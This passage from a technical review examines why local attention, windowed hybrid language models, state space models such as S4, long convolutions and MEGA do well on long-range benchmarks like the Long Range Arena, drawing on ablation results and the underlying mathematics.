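A local model can move information a long way through overlapping windows over several layers or through its global tokens. Xiong and colleagues removed these routes one at a time from the blockwise model. When they removed the overlap, they doubled the block size to 256 so that each token still attended to the same number of others.

| Blockwise model | Perplexity | TriviaQA (exact / F1) | Retrieval of documents | Hyperpartisan |
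|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.39 | 68.1 / 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| No overlap | 3.52 | 68.4 / 73.2 | 86.3 | 96.5 |
| No overlap, no global tokens | 3.54 | 56.5 / 61.0 | 85.4 | 94.6 |

Removing the overlap made the model worse at predicting hidden tokens but slightly better at all three tasks. Xiong and colleagues suspect that overlap lowers perplexity mainly because fewer tokens sit at the edge of a block, where they have context on only one side. The result held when they started from RoBERTa's trained weights, with separate blocks reaching an F1 of 77.9 on TriviaQA, against 77.8 for Longformer's overlapping windows, and processing more than twice as many words per second in pretraining.

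Global tokens mattered only on TriviaQA, where removing them lowered F1 by 12 points. The global tokens in that task were the words of the question, and without them, tokens outside the question's own block received no information about it. Performance therefore depended on distant access to the question, and much less on distant information from the rest of the document.

The other two tasks use the vector of a single token at the start of the document. With separate blocks and no global token, that vector depends only on the first 256 tokens. The model still scored 85.4 on retrieval, slightly above the complete version. Xiong and colleagues point out that the answers tend to appear near the beginning of a Wikipedia page.

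Larger blocks helped, but most of the F1 gain on TriviaQA came by 256 tokens. With separate blocks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, F1 was 68.9, 70.7, 73.2 and 73.5, and perplexity fell from 4.16 to 3.39.

Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2023), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, found much the same with other pretrained models. They cut documents into chunks of various lengths and compared the results with those for uncut documents. On TriviaQA, Longformer's F1 rose from 54.26 with chunks of 128 tokens to 63.88 with chunks of 512, and was about the same uncut (63.66). Giving the question's tokens global attention raised it to 72.96. But longer context kept helping on some tasks. On Qasper, which asks questions about scientific papers, a Longformer that generates text improved from 8.40 with chunks of 512 tokens to 18.79 uncut, and to 28.64 with global attention for the question.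 On summaries of government reports, its score rose from 53.86 to 56.60.

### The missing full-attention model

Xiong and colleagues found that local attention matches or beats several other efficient attention methods. Zimerman and Wolf cite their study as showing that full attention often does no better than local attention on long-range tasks, but the study did not test this, since neither its LRA table nor its pretraining table includes a transformer with full attention.

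The ablations give the stronger claim some support. F1 gained only 0.3 points when blocks grew from 256 to 512 tokens, so full attention over 4,096 tokens may not add much either. But this extrapolates from one task over three further doublings, and perplexity was still falling at 512. The "local" models that did well on TriviaQA also had global tokens, which let information pass between any two positions in the document in two layers.

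The closest comparison on the LRA itself is between the transformer of Ma and colleagues, which scored 60.49 on the three tasks, and the sliding window of Xiong and colleagues, which scored 61.6. This suggests that full attention has no large advantage on these tasks, although the two groups used different model sizes and training settings. The comparison does not cover Image and Pathfinder. When Zimerman and Wolf split the attention of their own modified transformer into separate chunks of 128, accuracy on Text barely changed (79.28% to 79.11%), but accuracy on Pathfinder fell from 81.62% to 54.61%.

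### How much distance language models use

Researchers have compared short and long attention more directly in language modelling, where the model predicts the next token of a text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that a recurrent network, an older architecture than the transformer, used about 200 tokens of context and was sensitive to word order only among nearby tokens.

Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, studied Transformer-XL, which splits text into segments and stores vectors from earlier segments as a memory that later tokens can attend to. Their 24-layer model processed Wikipedia text character by character. Normally, every layer had a memory of 2,304 positions in training and 6,000 in testing. They shortened it to 128 positions in some layers without changing the number of parameters.

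The model scored 0.9846 bits per character (lower is better) with long memories in all 24 layers, and 0.9916, or 0.7% more, with long memories in only four evenly spaced layers. Twelve long memories matched or slightly beat the full 24. A single long memory did noticeably worse, so distant text did help.

The position of the long memories mattered more than their number. Twelve in the lowest layers did worse than one in the top layer. On a word-level test, an 18-layer model had a perplexity of 18.3 with long memories in every layer, 18.4 with three spread through the network and 20.1 with three in the lowest layers. Rae and Razavi suggest that a network has to assemble characters into something like a name before it can usefully search for the name's earlier occurrences. Restricting attention also improved the model. Short memories of about 512 positions, combined with four long ones, reached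 0.974 bits, better than long memories throughout, although Rae and Razavi had the compute for only one run per design.

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) varied how much text a trained model could see, without retraining it. They used the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and accepts 8,192 tokens. Twenty of its 22 layers use only local attention, and the top two also group tokens by content, which lets them attend far back. On passages from old books, the model's perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling the earlier text, or replacing it with text from another book, made almost no difference overall.

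More context did help the model predict rare words, the later pieces of words that it splits up, and words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier. It helped more in novels than in magazines or textbooks. In one book, the model used a chapter heading 2,300 tokens back to predict the number of the next chapter.

Perplexity is an average, so it easily hides such cases. About 22,000 of the 220,000 tokens that Sun and colleagues tested had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier. If distant context lowered the perplexity of that tenth by 10% and did not affect the rest, overall perplexity would fall by only about 1%.

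### Models that mix windows and full attention

Many recent language models use the arrangement that Rae and Razavi's results favour, with short windows in most layers and full attention in a few. The main reason is saving memory, because a windowed layer only has to store the most recent tokens.

| Model | Year | Window (tokens) | Windowed layers to full layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 4,096 | 1 to 1 |
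| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 1,024 | 5 to 1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | 128 | 39 to 9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | 128 | 60 to 10 |

The Gemma models come from Google and the MiMo models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The figures are from *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) shows that Gemma 4 still has windowed layers.

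Google's developers tested the change on smaller text-only models. Using up to seven windowed layers for each full layer had minimal effect on perplexity, and they could also shorten the windows considerably without harming it. Perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model uses distant context, so this is weak evidence that the windows do no harm on tasks that need that context.

Xiaomi's developers made a more informative comparison by training versions of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same way, first on 250 billion tokens and then on 40 billion more in sequences of 32,768 tokens. One version used full attention in every layer, and the others combined full attention with windowed attention. Two of the combined versions also had an attention sink, a learned number added to the denominator of the softmax. Ordinary attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something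 even if nothing in its window is relevant. The sink lets the weights add up to less than one.

| Version | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | NoLiMa | RULER-32k | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Window 128, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 | – | – | – |
| Window 128, sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
| Window 512, sink | 58.3 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

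The first three columns are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the last three are tests with long inputs. Windows of 128 tokens matched or beat full attention on all six tests when they had sinks, but lost more than two points on MMLU and BBH without them. Xiaomi's report mentions sinks only for the mixed versions, so some of those versions' advantage may come from the sinks rather than the windows. Windows of 512 tokens did much worse than windows of 128 on two of the long-input tests, which would not be expected if wider windows were simply better.

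Xiaomi's developers hypothesise that very short windows push the windowed layers to specialise in local patterns, which reduces overfitting, and leave distant information to the full-attention layers. With longer windows, they suggest, the windowed layers also handle some of the distant information, but do so poorly. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that alternate windowed attention with recurrent layers. Its training procedure switches randomly between short and long windows so that the model relies less on the windowed layers for recall.

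The placement of the full layers still matters in models with about a billion parameters. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), the best results came from scattering these layers through the stack rather than putting them all at the start or the end.

### Why short windows do so well

One possible explanation is that most predictions need little distant context. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a supporting theoretical result that if the past and future of a sequence share only a limited amount of information, longer contexts must bring diminishing average gains. *SSA* (2025) reports that NSA, a method that selects which parts of a text to attend to, owes much of its good perplexity to an additional 128-token local window.

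But the need for context varies a great deal between tasks, and multiple-choice benchmarks alone can understate it. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, let each token in already trained language models attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent, without retraining the models. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models kept 99% of their original scores. On GSM8K, where the model writes out solutions to school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 50.8% to 2.7%. With windows of 512 tokens, it recovered to 49.2%.

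Another explanation is that models fail to use distant context that would help them. Sun and colleagues had their models choose which of six passages continued a book, and accuracy did not improve beyond 2,000 tokens of context. Qin and colleagues had models link expressions that refer to the same person or thing. Longformer with a longer view did no better than the short-view version on pairs that were far apart, and its accuracy fell more with distance. These results are about particular models, however. MiMo-V2-Flash retrieves information from texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens with almost 100% success, so a transformer can learn to use a long context when its training requires it.

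Short windows could also be sufficient because stacked layers pass information from one window to the next, but the evidence for this is poor. Xiong and colleagues prevented this by removing the overlap between windows, and accuracy on their tasks didn't fall. Sun and colleagues also tested a version of their model with only local attention. Its stacked layers could reach back about 5,000 tokens, but it never used more than 3,000.

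*INTRA* (2026) includes a harder test, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to find a fact planted in a long text after limited retraining. With windows of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers, information could in theory travel about 131,000 tokens, but the model's score fell from 1.000 on texts of 4,000 tokens to 0.111 on texts of 32,000. MiMo-V2.6-Pro accepts up to a million tokens, but its sixty layers with 128-token windows could carry information at most 7,620 tokens, so its ten full-attention layers have to carry it over longer distances.

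Short windows work well for language models mainly because most tokens depend on nearby text, and a few full-attention layers or global tokens handle the rest. That explanation doesn't necessarily apply to the LRA, where models learn from labels alone. On ListOps, where brackets are widely separated, Xiong and colleagues' eight variants all scored between 37% and 38%, as did Ma and colleagues' full transformer. Short windows matched wider attention on this task because both did badly; state space models later reached about 60%.

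## 2021 to 2022: State space models and long convolutions take the lead

The first large improvement on the LRA came from a model without attention. In 2021, Gu and colleagues published S4, a state space model whose first version averaged 80.48% over the six tasks, when every transformer variant was below 60%. S4 was also the first model to beat chance on Path-X. Several groups then simplified S4 or combined its ideas with attention, and their models scored about as well or better. The simplifications are relevant to the locality explanation because each removed something that S4 had seemed to need.

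### How S4 works

S4 begins with a system in continuous time:

x′(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)
y(t) = Cx(t)

Here u is the input signal, y is the output, and x is a hidden state of N numbers (64 in the LRA models). The first equation gives the state's rate of change. If the state is a single number and A = −1, an input's effect on it decays as e⁻ᵗ.

A row of pixels or letters has no continuous time, so S4 treats its elements as samples of a signal, taken every Δ units of time. A standard approximation, the bilinear method, turns the system into a recurrence xₙ = Āxₙ₋₁ + B̄uₙ with

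Ā = (I − ΔA/2)⁻¹(I + ΔA/2)
B̄ = (I − ΔA/2)⁻¹ΔB

With A = −1, the factor Ā equals (1 − Δ/2)/(1 + Δ/2), which is 0.905 for Δ = 0.1 and 0.999 for Δ = 0.001. Each step multiplies the old state by this factor, so the step size determines how long the memory lasts. S4 runs a separate copy of the system for each feature of the input, starts their step sizes at values spread between 0.001 and 0.1, and adjusts them in training.

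The starting value of A comes from *HiPPO* (2020), a method for compressing the history of a signal into a fixed number of coefficients. The coefficients belong to a series of polynomials whose weighted sum approximates everything the system has received so far. Roughly, the first records the average level, the second the trend, and later ones finer detail. Each new input changes all of them, and the HiPPO matrix specifies how:

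Aₙₖ = −√((2n+1)(2k+1)) if n > k, −(n+1) if n = k, and 0 if n < k

For N = 3, the rows of the matrix are (−1, 0, 0), (−1.73, −2, 0) and (−2.24, −3.87, −3). In a predecessor of S4, replacing a random matrix with this one raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time.

That predecessor was too slow for general use. S4 is a linear recurrence, so its output is a convolution, and the kernel weight for distance k is CĀᵏB̄. Computing the kernel for Path-X requires more than 16,000 powers of a 64 × 64 matrix. This would be easy with a diagonal matrix, because only its 64 diagonal entries would need to be raised to each power. The HiPPO matrix can be diagonalized in theory, but the change of coordinates involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3). For N = 64 that is about 5 × 10²⁵, too large for accurate computer arithmetic.

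Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the HiPPO matrix A as the difference of two matrices. Let P be the column of numbers √(n + ½). Adding PPᵀ to A leaves −½ everywhere on the diagonal and makes each entry above the diagonal the negative of its mirror image below. Such a matrix has a diagonal form Λ in coordinates that do not magnify rounding errors. In those coordinates, A is Λ − PP*, where PP* has rank one (its rows are all multiples of a single row).

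S4 then computes the kernel in four steps:

1. It considers the sum K₀ + K₁z + K₂z² + … at as many values of z as the sequence has positions, spaced evenly round the unit circle. These sums make up the kernel's Fourier transform.
2. Successive weights contain successive powers of Ā, so the sum is a geometric series, and one matrix inverse replaces all the powers.
3. The Woodbury identity, a rule from linear algebra, gives the inverse of a diagonal matrix with a rank-one correction in terms of the inverse of the diagonal part, which only requires division.
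4. An inverse Fourier transform recovers the kernel.

Computation grows roughly with N + L instead of N²L, where L is the sequence length. For a layer with 512 features, a training step took 4.75 milliseconds, compared with 140.7 for the predecessor. After the convolution, a linear layer mixes the features at each position and a nonlinear function follows, so the network as a whole is nonlinear. The network ends with mean pooling and a classifier.

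### The LRA scores and their revision

The table compares the two published versions of S4 with the transformer that the developers of Luna retrained in 2021.

| Task | Transformer, retrained | S4, first version | S4, updated | Gain between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 37.11 | 58.35 | 59.60 | 1.25 |
| Text | 65.21 | 76.02 | 86.82 | 10.80 |
| Retrieval | 79.14 | 87.09 | 90.90 | 3.81 |
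| Image | 42.94 | 87.26 | 88.65 | 1.39 |
| Pathfinder | 71.83 | 86.05 | 94.20 | 8.15 |
| Path-X | chance | 88.10 | 96.35 | 8.25 |
| Six-task average | 57.71 (Path-X as 50) | 80.48 | 86.09 | 5.61 |

On Image, S4 scored more than twice as high as the transformer from the start. Its lead on Retrieval was only 8 points because longer training had already raised the transformer's score there.

*How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports the updated scores. The basic model is the same, but *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists several changes around it, the most visible being bidirectional processing. The first S4 was causal, which is necessary for generating text but pointless for classifying a sequence that the model already has in full. The updated version joins two kernels back to back, one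 covering earlier positions and the other later ones. In a flattened picture, a pixel's vector can then take in the rows below as well as the rows above.

How much of the 5.61 points this contributed is unknown, because Gu and colleagues did not compare one-directional and bidirectional models on the LRA. They made that comparison on Speech Commands, where a model identifies which of 35 words is spoken in a clip of 16,000 sound samples. Making the models bidirectional raised S4's accuracy from 93.60% to 96.08% and that of four related models by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

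The new models also used a gate in place of the layer that mixes features, a different learning rate schedule, and, on almost all tasks, weight decay, which discourages large weights. Almost all of them had six layers with 256 features. The first Text model had only four layers with 64 features, so much of the nearly 11-point gain on Text may come from the larger size. The first Pathfinder and Path-X models were already the larger size, and scores on both tasks still rose by about 8 points. Bidirectional kernels are a plausible cause of those gains, but so are the gate and the training changes.

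Path-X also required the model to retain information for longer. Gu and colleagues lowered the smallest starting step size for this task to about 0.0001, which slows the decay enough for part of an input to remain across the whole sequence. Setting it too low made training unreliable. A wide range of step sizes worked best, which gave the model both short and long memories.

### What the HiPPO matrix preserves

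S4 used the HiPPO matrix to preserve distant inputs, but at first there was no proof that the matrix did so within S4. *HiPPO* had derived it for a different system, x′(t) = (1/t)(Ax(t) + Bu(t)), whose state summarises the input from time 0 to t, weighting every part equally. The factor 1/t slows the system as the history grows. A convolution has to treat every position alike, so S4 dropped the factor, and the original derivation no longer applied.

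Gu and colleagues supplied the missing mathematics in *How to Train Your HiPPO*. They proved that the system without 1/t builds its kernels out of the functions

Kₙ(t) = e⁻ᵗLₙ(e⁻ᵗ)

where the Lₙ are Legendre polynomials, a standard family, scaled to the interval from 0 to 1. The state still summarises the entire past, but with weight e⁻ᵗ on what happened t units ago. It can reconstruct recent inputs accurately and older ones more and more coarsely. In a sequence, the average distance under this weighting is about 1/Δ positions, or 10 to 1,000 for the usual step sizes. So the matrix that was supposed to explain S4's long memory also builds in a preference for recent inputs.

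They also built S4-FouT, a variant that represents a window of 2/Δ positions with sines and cosines, where Δ is the step size. It gives every position in the window equal weight and ignores everything beyond. S4-FouT averaged 83.48% over the five shorter tasks, against 84.03% for S4, so a high score does not require the exponential decay from the HiPPO matrix. But with a step size of 0.001, the window is 2,000 positions long, enough to cover an entire picture in Image or Pathfinder, so this result does not show that short windows suffice.

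S4-FouT failed on Path-X. Gu and colleagues attribute this to its finite window, but there is reason to doubt that, since at a step size of 0.0001 the window would cover 20,000 positions, more than the whole sequence. S4D-Lin also failed on Path-X, even though its kernels fade gradually and never cut off.

In a separate, direct test of memory, the model received 4,000 steps of random signal and had to output the same signal 1,000 steps late. A transformer did no better than guessing, with an error of about 0.43. With step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, a single S4 layer had an error of 0.038 and a single S4-FouT layer 0.147. S4-FouT's error was almost four times S4's, yet the two models are half a point apart on the five LRA tasks. These were single layers with larger states than the LRA models, but the result counts against the idea that the benchmark mainly rewards precise recall of distant inputs.

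The HiPPO matrix seems to help S4 mainly by making it generalise better. Gu and colleagues trained small models, with at most 100,000 parameters, to classify CIFAR-10 pictures one pixel at a time, and compared different starting values of A. When training could change A, every model reached perfect accuracy on the training pictures, but accuracy on held-out pictures differed by more than 15 points, and random starting values did worse than HiPPO. This benefit could come from favouring recent inputs, but it could also come from smooth kernels or a good range of frequencies.

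### Doing without parts of S4

*Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces (2022)* removed the rank-one correction altogether and kept only the diagonal part of the HiPPO matrix. The resulting model, DSS, performed nearly as well as S4. Gu and colleagues explained why in their study of diagonal models. As the state grows, the diagonal part alone, with B halved, produces the same basic kernels as the complete matrix. They also proposed a simple formula for the diagonal entries:

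Aₙ = −½ + i(N/π)(N/(2n+1) − 1)

The real part, −½, sets how fast each term of the kernel fades, and the imaginary part sets how fast it oscillates. This model, S4D-Inv, averaged 85.50% over the six tasks.

Multiplying all the imaginary parts by 0.01 or by 100 leaves a kernel's rate of decay unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 pixel sequences by 5 to 8 points. The right rate of decay is therefore not enough to make a kernel a good starting point.

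The linear recurrent unit of Orvieto and colleagues goes further and dispenses with the continuous system, so it needs no discretisation and no HiPPO matrix. It starts directly from a diagonal recurrence:

xₖ = Λxₖ₋₁ + γ ⊙ (Buₖ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ holds one positive scaling factor for each entry of the state. The scaling matters because inputs accumulate when the state decays slowly. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, an entry with eigenvalue λ ends up with variance 1/(1 − |λ|²), which is about 500 when |λ| = 0.999. Multiplying the inputs by √(1 − |λ|²) brings the variance back to 1. The model scores 94.2% on Path-X, so the long memory this task seems to require doesn't depend on polynomials or continuous time.

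The S5 layer, introduced in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022), is a different simplification of S4. It keeps the theory but replaces S4's many separate systems with a single one that takes in all the features together. S5 averaged 87.4% over the six tasks and reached 98.5% on Path-X.

Li and colleagues also discarded the state. They argued that S4 works because the number of parameters in its kernel grows more slowly than the sequence length and the kernel's weights shrink with distance. To test whether these two properties were enough, they designed SGConv, a convolution that has both without recurrence.

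SGConv builds its kernel from pieces of increasing length, each stretched from the same number of learned values, d:

K = (1/Z)[k₀, k₁, k₂, …], where kᵢ = αⁱ · stretch(wᵢ)

Each wᵢ is a list of d learned numbers, and Z sets the kernel's overall scale. On Path-X, d was 64. The first two pieces cover 64 positions each, and each later piece is twice as long as the one before it, up to 8,192, for a total of 16,384 positions. The kernel needs only nine lists of 64 numbers, or 576 parameters per feature instead of 16,384. It can change sharply from one position to the next at short distances, but only gradually at long ones.

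The factor α, usually ½, makes the weights decay with distance. Each piece is about twice as long as the last and has half the weight, so the weights start out roughly proportional to 1/distance. They decline much more gently than S4's exponentials. Between distances of 1,000 and 10,000, a weight proportional to 1/distance falls tenfold, while an exponential with a factor of 0.999 per step falls about 8,000-fold.

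SGConv averaged 87.17% over the six tasks, slightly above the updated S4, which shows that a model can do well on the LRA without a state space model. The evidence for the second condition is narrower, because Li and colleagues published a comparison of decay rates only for Text. They multiplied the weight at position p by 1/pᵗ, with t between 0 and 2, and found that decay was crucial for good accuracy. On Path-X, the task with the longest sequences, a mixture of decaying and non-decaying kernels did best. Li and colleagues gave different features values of α between 1 (no built-in decay) and ⅓ and initialized the kernels as cosine waves, and the two changes together improved accuracy by about 1 point.

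The condition on parameters turned out not to be strictly necessary, because there are other ways to stop a long kernel from fitting noise. In *Simple Hardware-Efficient Long Convolutions for Sequence Modeling*, Fu, Epstein and colleagues (2023) learned the kernel weights directly, one for each distance. Shrinking the weights during training ("squashing" them) produced smooth kernels and raised the LRA average to 86.60%, on par with state space models. Smoothness does not imply decay, since a smooth kernel can give distant positions as much weight as near ones.

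### MEGA: a moving average inside attention

S4 and its simplifications replaced attention, so comparing them with transformers changes nearly everything about the model at once. In *Mega*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) kept attention and added a preference for recent positions. They argued that attention has a weak inductive bias because it must learn every pattern of dependence from the data, which is hard when sequences are long.

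Their addition is an exponential moving average, a standard tool for smoothing time series:

yₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)yₜ₋₁

Substituting the formula into itself gives the kernel. With α = 0.5,

yₜ = 0.5xₜ + 0.25xₜ₋₁ + 0.125xₜ₋₂ + 0.0625xₜ₋₃ + …

MEGA uses a "damped" version in which the factor on the old average is 1 − αδ, and training chooses both α and δ between 0 and 1. Setting δ below 1 lets the past fade more slowly without reducing the weight on the present:

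| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, no damping | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| α = 0.5, δ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.211 | 0.158 |
| α = 0.1, no damping | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

Each feature has h such averages, and a learned weighted sum combines them. The result is a small diagonal state space model whose eigenvalues are real numbers between 0 and 1, so each term decays without oscillating.

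The queries and keys of a single attention head then come from the averaged sequence, while the values come from the original sequence. So a query for one letter of a review can reflect the letters before it, which makes it easier to match words or parts of words. The averages also feed two gates and go directly into the layer's output, so some information can bypass attention.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Five-task average | Six-task average |
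|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, retrained | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 42.94 | 71.83 | chance | 59.24 | 57.71 (Path-X as 50) |
| S4, updated | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 96.35 | 84.03 | 86.09 |
| S4D-Inv | 60.18 | 87.34 | 91.09 | 87.83 | 93.78 | 92.80 | 84.04 | 85.50 |
| SGConv | 61.45 | 89.20 | 91.11 | 87.97 | 95.46 | 97.83 | 85.04 | 87.17 |
| MEGA | 63.14 | 90.43 | 91.25 | 90.44 | 96.01 | 97.98 | 86.25 | 88.21 |
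| MEGA-chunk | 58.76 | 90.19 | 90.97 | 85.80 | 94.41 | 93.81 | 84.03 | 85.66 |

MEGA's score is an average over five runs of models about as large as the first S4 models. MEGA beats the retrained transformer by an average of 27 points across five tasks, so attention does not by itself prevent a high score.

Ma and colleagues varied h, the number of moving averages per feature, to test what the averages contributed on Text and Image. Accuracy on both tasks fell steeply at h = 0, and a single average per feature recovered much of the loss. This test is closer to a controlled experiment than any comparison between S4 and a transformer, since the rest of the architecture stays the same.

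MEGA-chunk restricts attention to separate blocks of 128 positions, or 4,096 on Path-X, so only the moving averages can carry information between blocks. It scored 2.55 points lower than full MEGA on the six-task average and ran about 5.5 times as fast as the standard transformer on Text. With blocks of 16 positions, it still scored around 90% on Text and 75% on Image. Sixteen letters is two or three words, so good performance on Text evidently doesn't require attention between distant parts of a review. Image depends more on block size, which makes sense because 16 pixels is only half a row, so a block never contains both a pixel and the one below it.

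### Two readings of the same scores

By the end of 2022, there were two explanations for why these models did so well. One was that they retain information from distant inputs. This was the original argument for S4, and Path-X is the best evidence for it, since S4's kernels had to start with long memories to solve that task. Gu and colleagues also examined a trained Path-X model and found that the kernels in its last layer spanned all 16,384 positions.

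The other explanation is that the models succeed because they favour nearby positions. Li and colleagues and the developers of MEGA both gave this bias a central role, and their ablations support the explanation on Text and, in MEGA's case, on Image. The Path-X kernels also provide some support, since those in the first layer picked out features from only a few rows of the picture.

An ordinary transformer has no initial preference for nearby positions, and it may not learn to use the distant ones it can reach. Either problem could explain its low scores. The higher scores of S4, SGConv and MEGA don't show which explanation is right, because these models both favor nearby positions and use distant ones. S4 combines memories of about ten positions with others of a thousand or more, SGConv's kernel weights decline with distance but cover the whole sequence, and MEGA adds a moving average to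 full attention.

MEGA's ablation doesn't settle the matter either. A moving average with a small α has a long memory, so removing it takes away both a preference for recent inputs and a way to carry information over long distances. Path-X is also ambiguous, because flattening the image separates vertical neighbours. A kernel has to span several hundred positions to follow a line through just a few rows, so a model may need a long kernel even to capture local structure in the image.

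Neither explanation easily fits all the results. Access to distant positions does not seem to be enough, because full attention has it and still does poorly. Restricting a model to nearby positions does not seem to be enough either, because the sliding-window transformers of 2021 scored 65.7% on Text, over 20 points below the updated S4. A defender of the locality explanation can reply that a window only excludes distant positions, whereas a decaying kernel gives more weight to nearer positions.

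S4's advantage on the LRA did not carry over to language modelling, either. *Mega* reports perplexities on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, of 18.66 for a transformer and 20.95 for S4, where lower is better. MEGA, which has both attention and a moving average, scored 18.07. A transformer trained on a large amount of text can therefore do without whatever helps S4 on the LRA.

Separating the explanations requires changing one property while holding the others fixed. For example, researchers can give a transformer a preference for nearby positions without adding another way for it to receive information from distant ones, or shorten a convolutional model's kernels and measure how much accuracy falls.

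## 2023: The proposal that transformers lack a bias towards nearby positions

In November 2023, Zimerman and Wolf proposed that transformers do badly on the LRA because nothing in their design favours nearby positions. To test this, they added two fixed operations to attention and left the rest of the transformer unchanged. The resulting Local and Smooth (LaS) attention adds no learned parameters and uses no recurrence or long convolution. In principle, it therefore tests the locality explanation more cleanly than a comparison with S4 does.

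They arrived at the proposal by elimination. They argue that neither expressiveness nor optimisation is likely to be the trouble, which leaves generalisation.

### Whether a transformer can represent the solution

Zimerman and Wolf trained large transformers on the LRA with the validation examples mixed into the training data, and the models reached nearly 100% accuracy. Large transformers can therefore fit nearly all these examples, though possibly by memorising them. The experiment is more informative about optimisation, because training found weights that fit the data, at least in large models.

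They also proved a theorem: a single attention layer with N heads and enough width can reproduce any state space layer with N channels. The proof matches one head to one channel. A state space channel computes a convolution, so the head has to reproduce the kernel weights K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, up to the sequence length L. The construction has four steps:

1. Attach to each input a vector with a 1 in the place of its own position and 0 everywhere else. The query and key matrices can then produce any table of scores, with a separate number for each pair of positions. The contents of the sequence play no part in it.
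2. Set the score between position i and an earlier position j to ln Kᵢ₋ⱼ. The softmax exponentiates scores, which turns this back into Kᵢ₋ⱼ. Later positions get ln 0, or minus infinity, and so no weight.
3. The softmax also divides by the sum of the row, which differs from one position to the next. To even this out, add an empty token whose value is zero and give it whatever weight brings each row up to the same total c, the sum of the whole kernel.
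4. Multiply the values by c to cancel the division.

If the kernel is 4, 2, 1, then c = 7. At the second position, the head puts a weight of 2/7 on the first input, 4/7 on the second and 1/7 on the empty token. Multiplying by 7 gives 2u₀ + 4u₁, which is the convolution's output.

As written, the proof covers only kernels without negative weights, although Zimerman and Wolf say it holds for any kernel. It excludes S4's oscillating kernels, which have negative weights, because a negative number has no real logarithm. The proof is easy to repair by using one head to reproduce the positive weights and another to reproduce the absolute values of the negative ones. The output matrix can then subtract the second from the first. This doubles the number of heads.

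The required width is a more serious limit. The construction needs vectors of L + 1 numbers, which is 1,025 for Image and 16,385 for Path-X, whereas models trained on the LRA usually have a few hundred features. The theorem shows what attention can do in principle, but it does not establish what those narrower models can do.

A kernel that decays geometrically, as λᵏ, needs much less. Its logarithm, k ln λ, falls linearly with distance. This is ALiBi's penalty with slope m = −ln λ. A head with ALiBi and constant query-key scores therefore computes an exponential moving average, apart from normalisation.

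### Whether training can find it

In a recurrent network, the influence of one token on another passes through every step in between, and the gradients (the values used to update the weights during training) can shrink or explode along the way. Attention compares every pair of positions directly and in the same way, so Zimerman and Wolf conclude that there is no reason for gradients to vanish more often for distant pairs than for near ones. They add that residual connections (which add each layer's input to its output) and normalisation layers keep transformer training relatively stable.

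They also cite Orvieto and colleagues as showing that gradient problems on the LRA come from the many nonlinear operations between distant tokens. Orvieto and colleagues' results only partly support this. Removing the nonlinearity from a recurrent network raised accuracy from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps and from 87.2% to 89.1% on Text, but barely changed it on Retrieval. On Pathfinder and Path-X, the network stayed at chance with or without the nonlinearity.

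The same experiment does suggest that long paths between tokens don't explain why some models do worse than others on Text. The nonlinear network has to carry information through every letter in turn, yet it scored over 20 points higher than the retrained transformer of 2021, which connects tokens directly.

However, the argument about pairs rules out only failures that get worse with distance, and training can also fail equally at all distances. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) shows that the gradients of the query and key matrices become vanishingly small when the tokens' vectors are nearly identical at the start of training. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), attention that spreads evenly over all tokens makes their vectors nearly identical, and sufficiently strong residual connections prevent this. Theory therefore gives some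 support to the point about residual connections, but only if they are strong enough.

Treating all pairs alike also has a cost. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, vⱼ is the value at j and oᵢ is the output at i, then a small change in the score sᵢⱼ changes the output at the rate

∂oᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(vⱼ − oᵢ)

With even attention over 1,024 pixels, every attention weight aᵢⱼ is 1/1,024. A pixel's neighbours therefore start with no more influence than any other pixel, and the model has to learn from the labels that they matter. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) later found evidence that this kind of learning fails, since transformers trained from scratch did not fully fit even their training examples.

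### The case for generalisation

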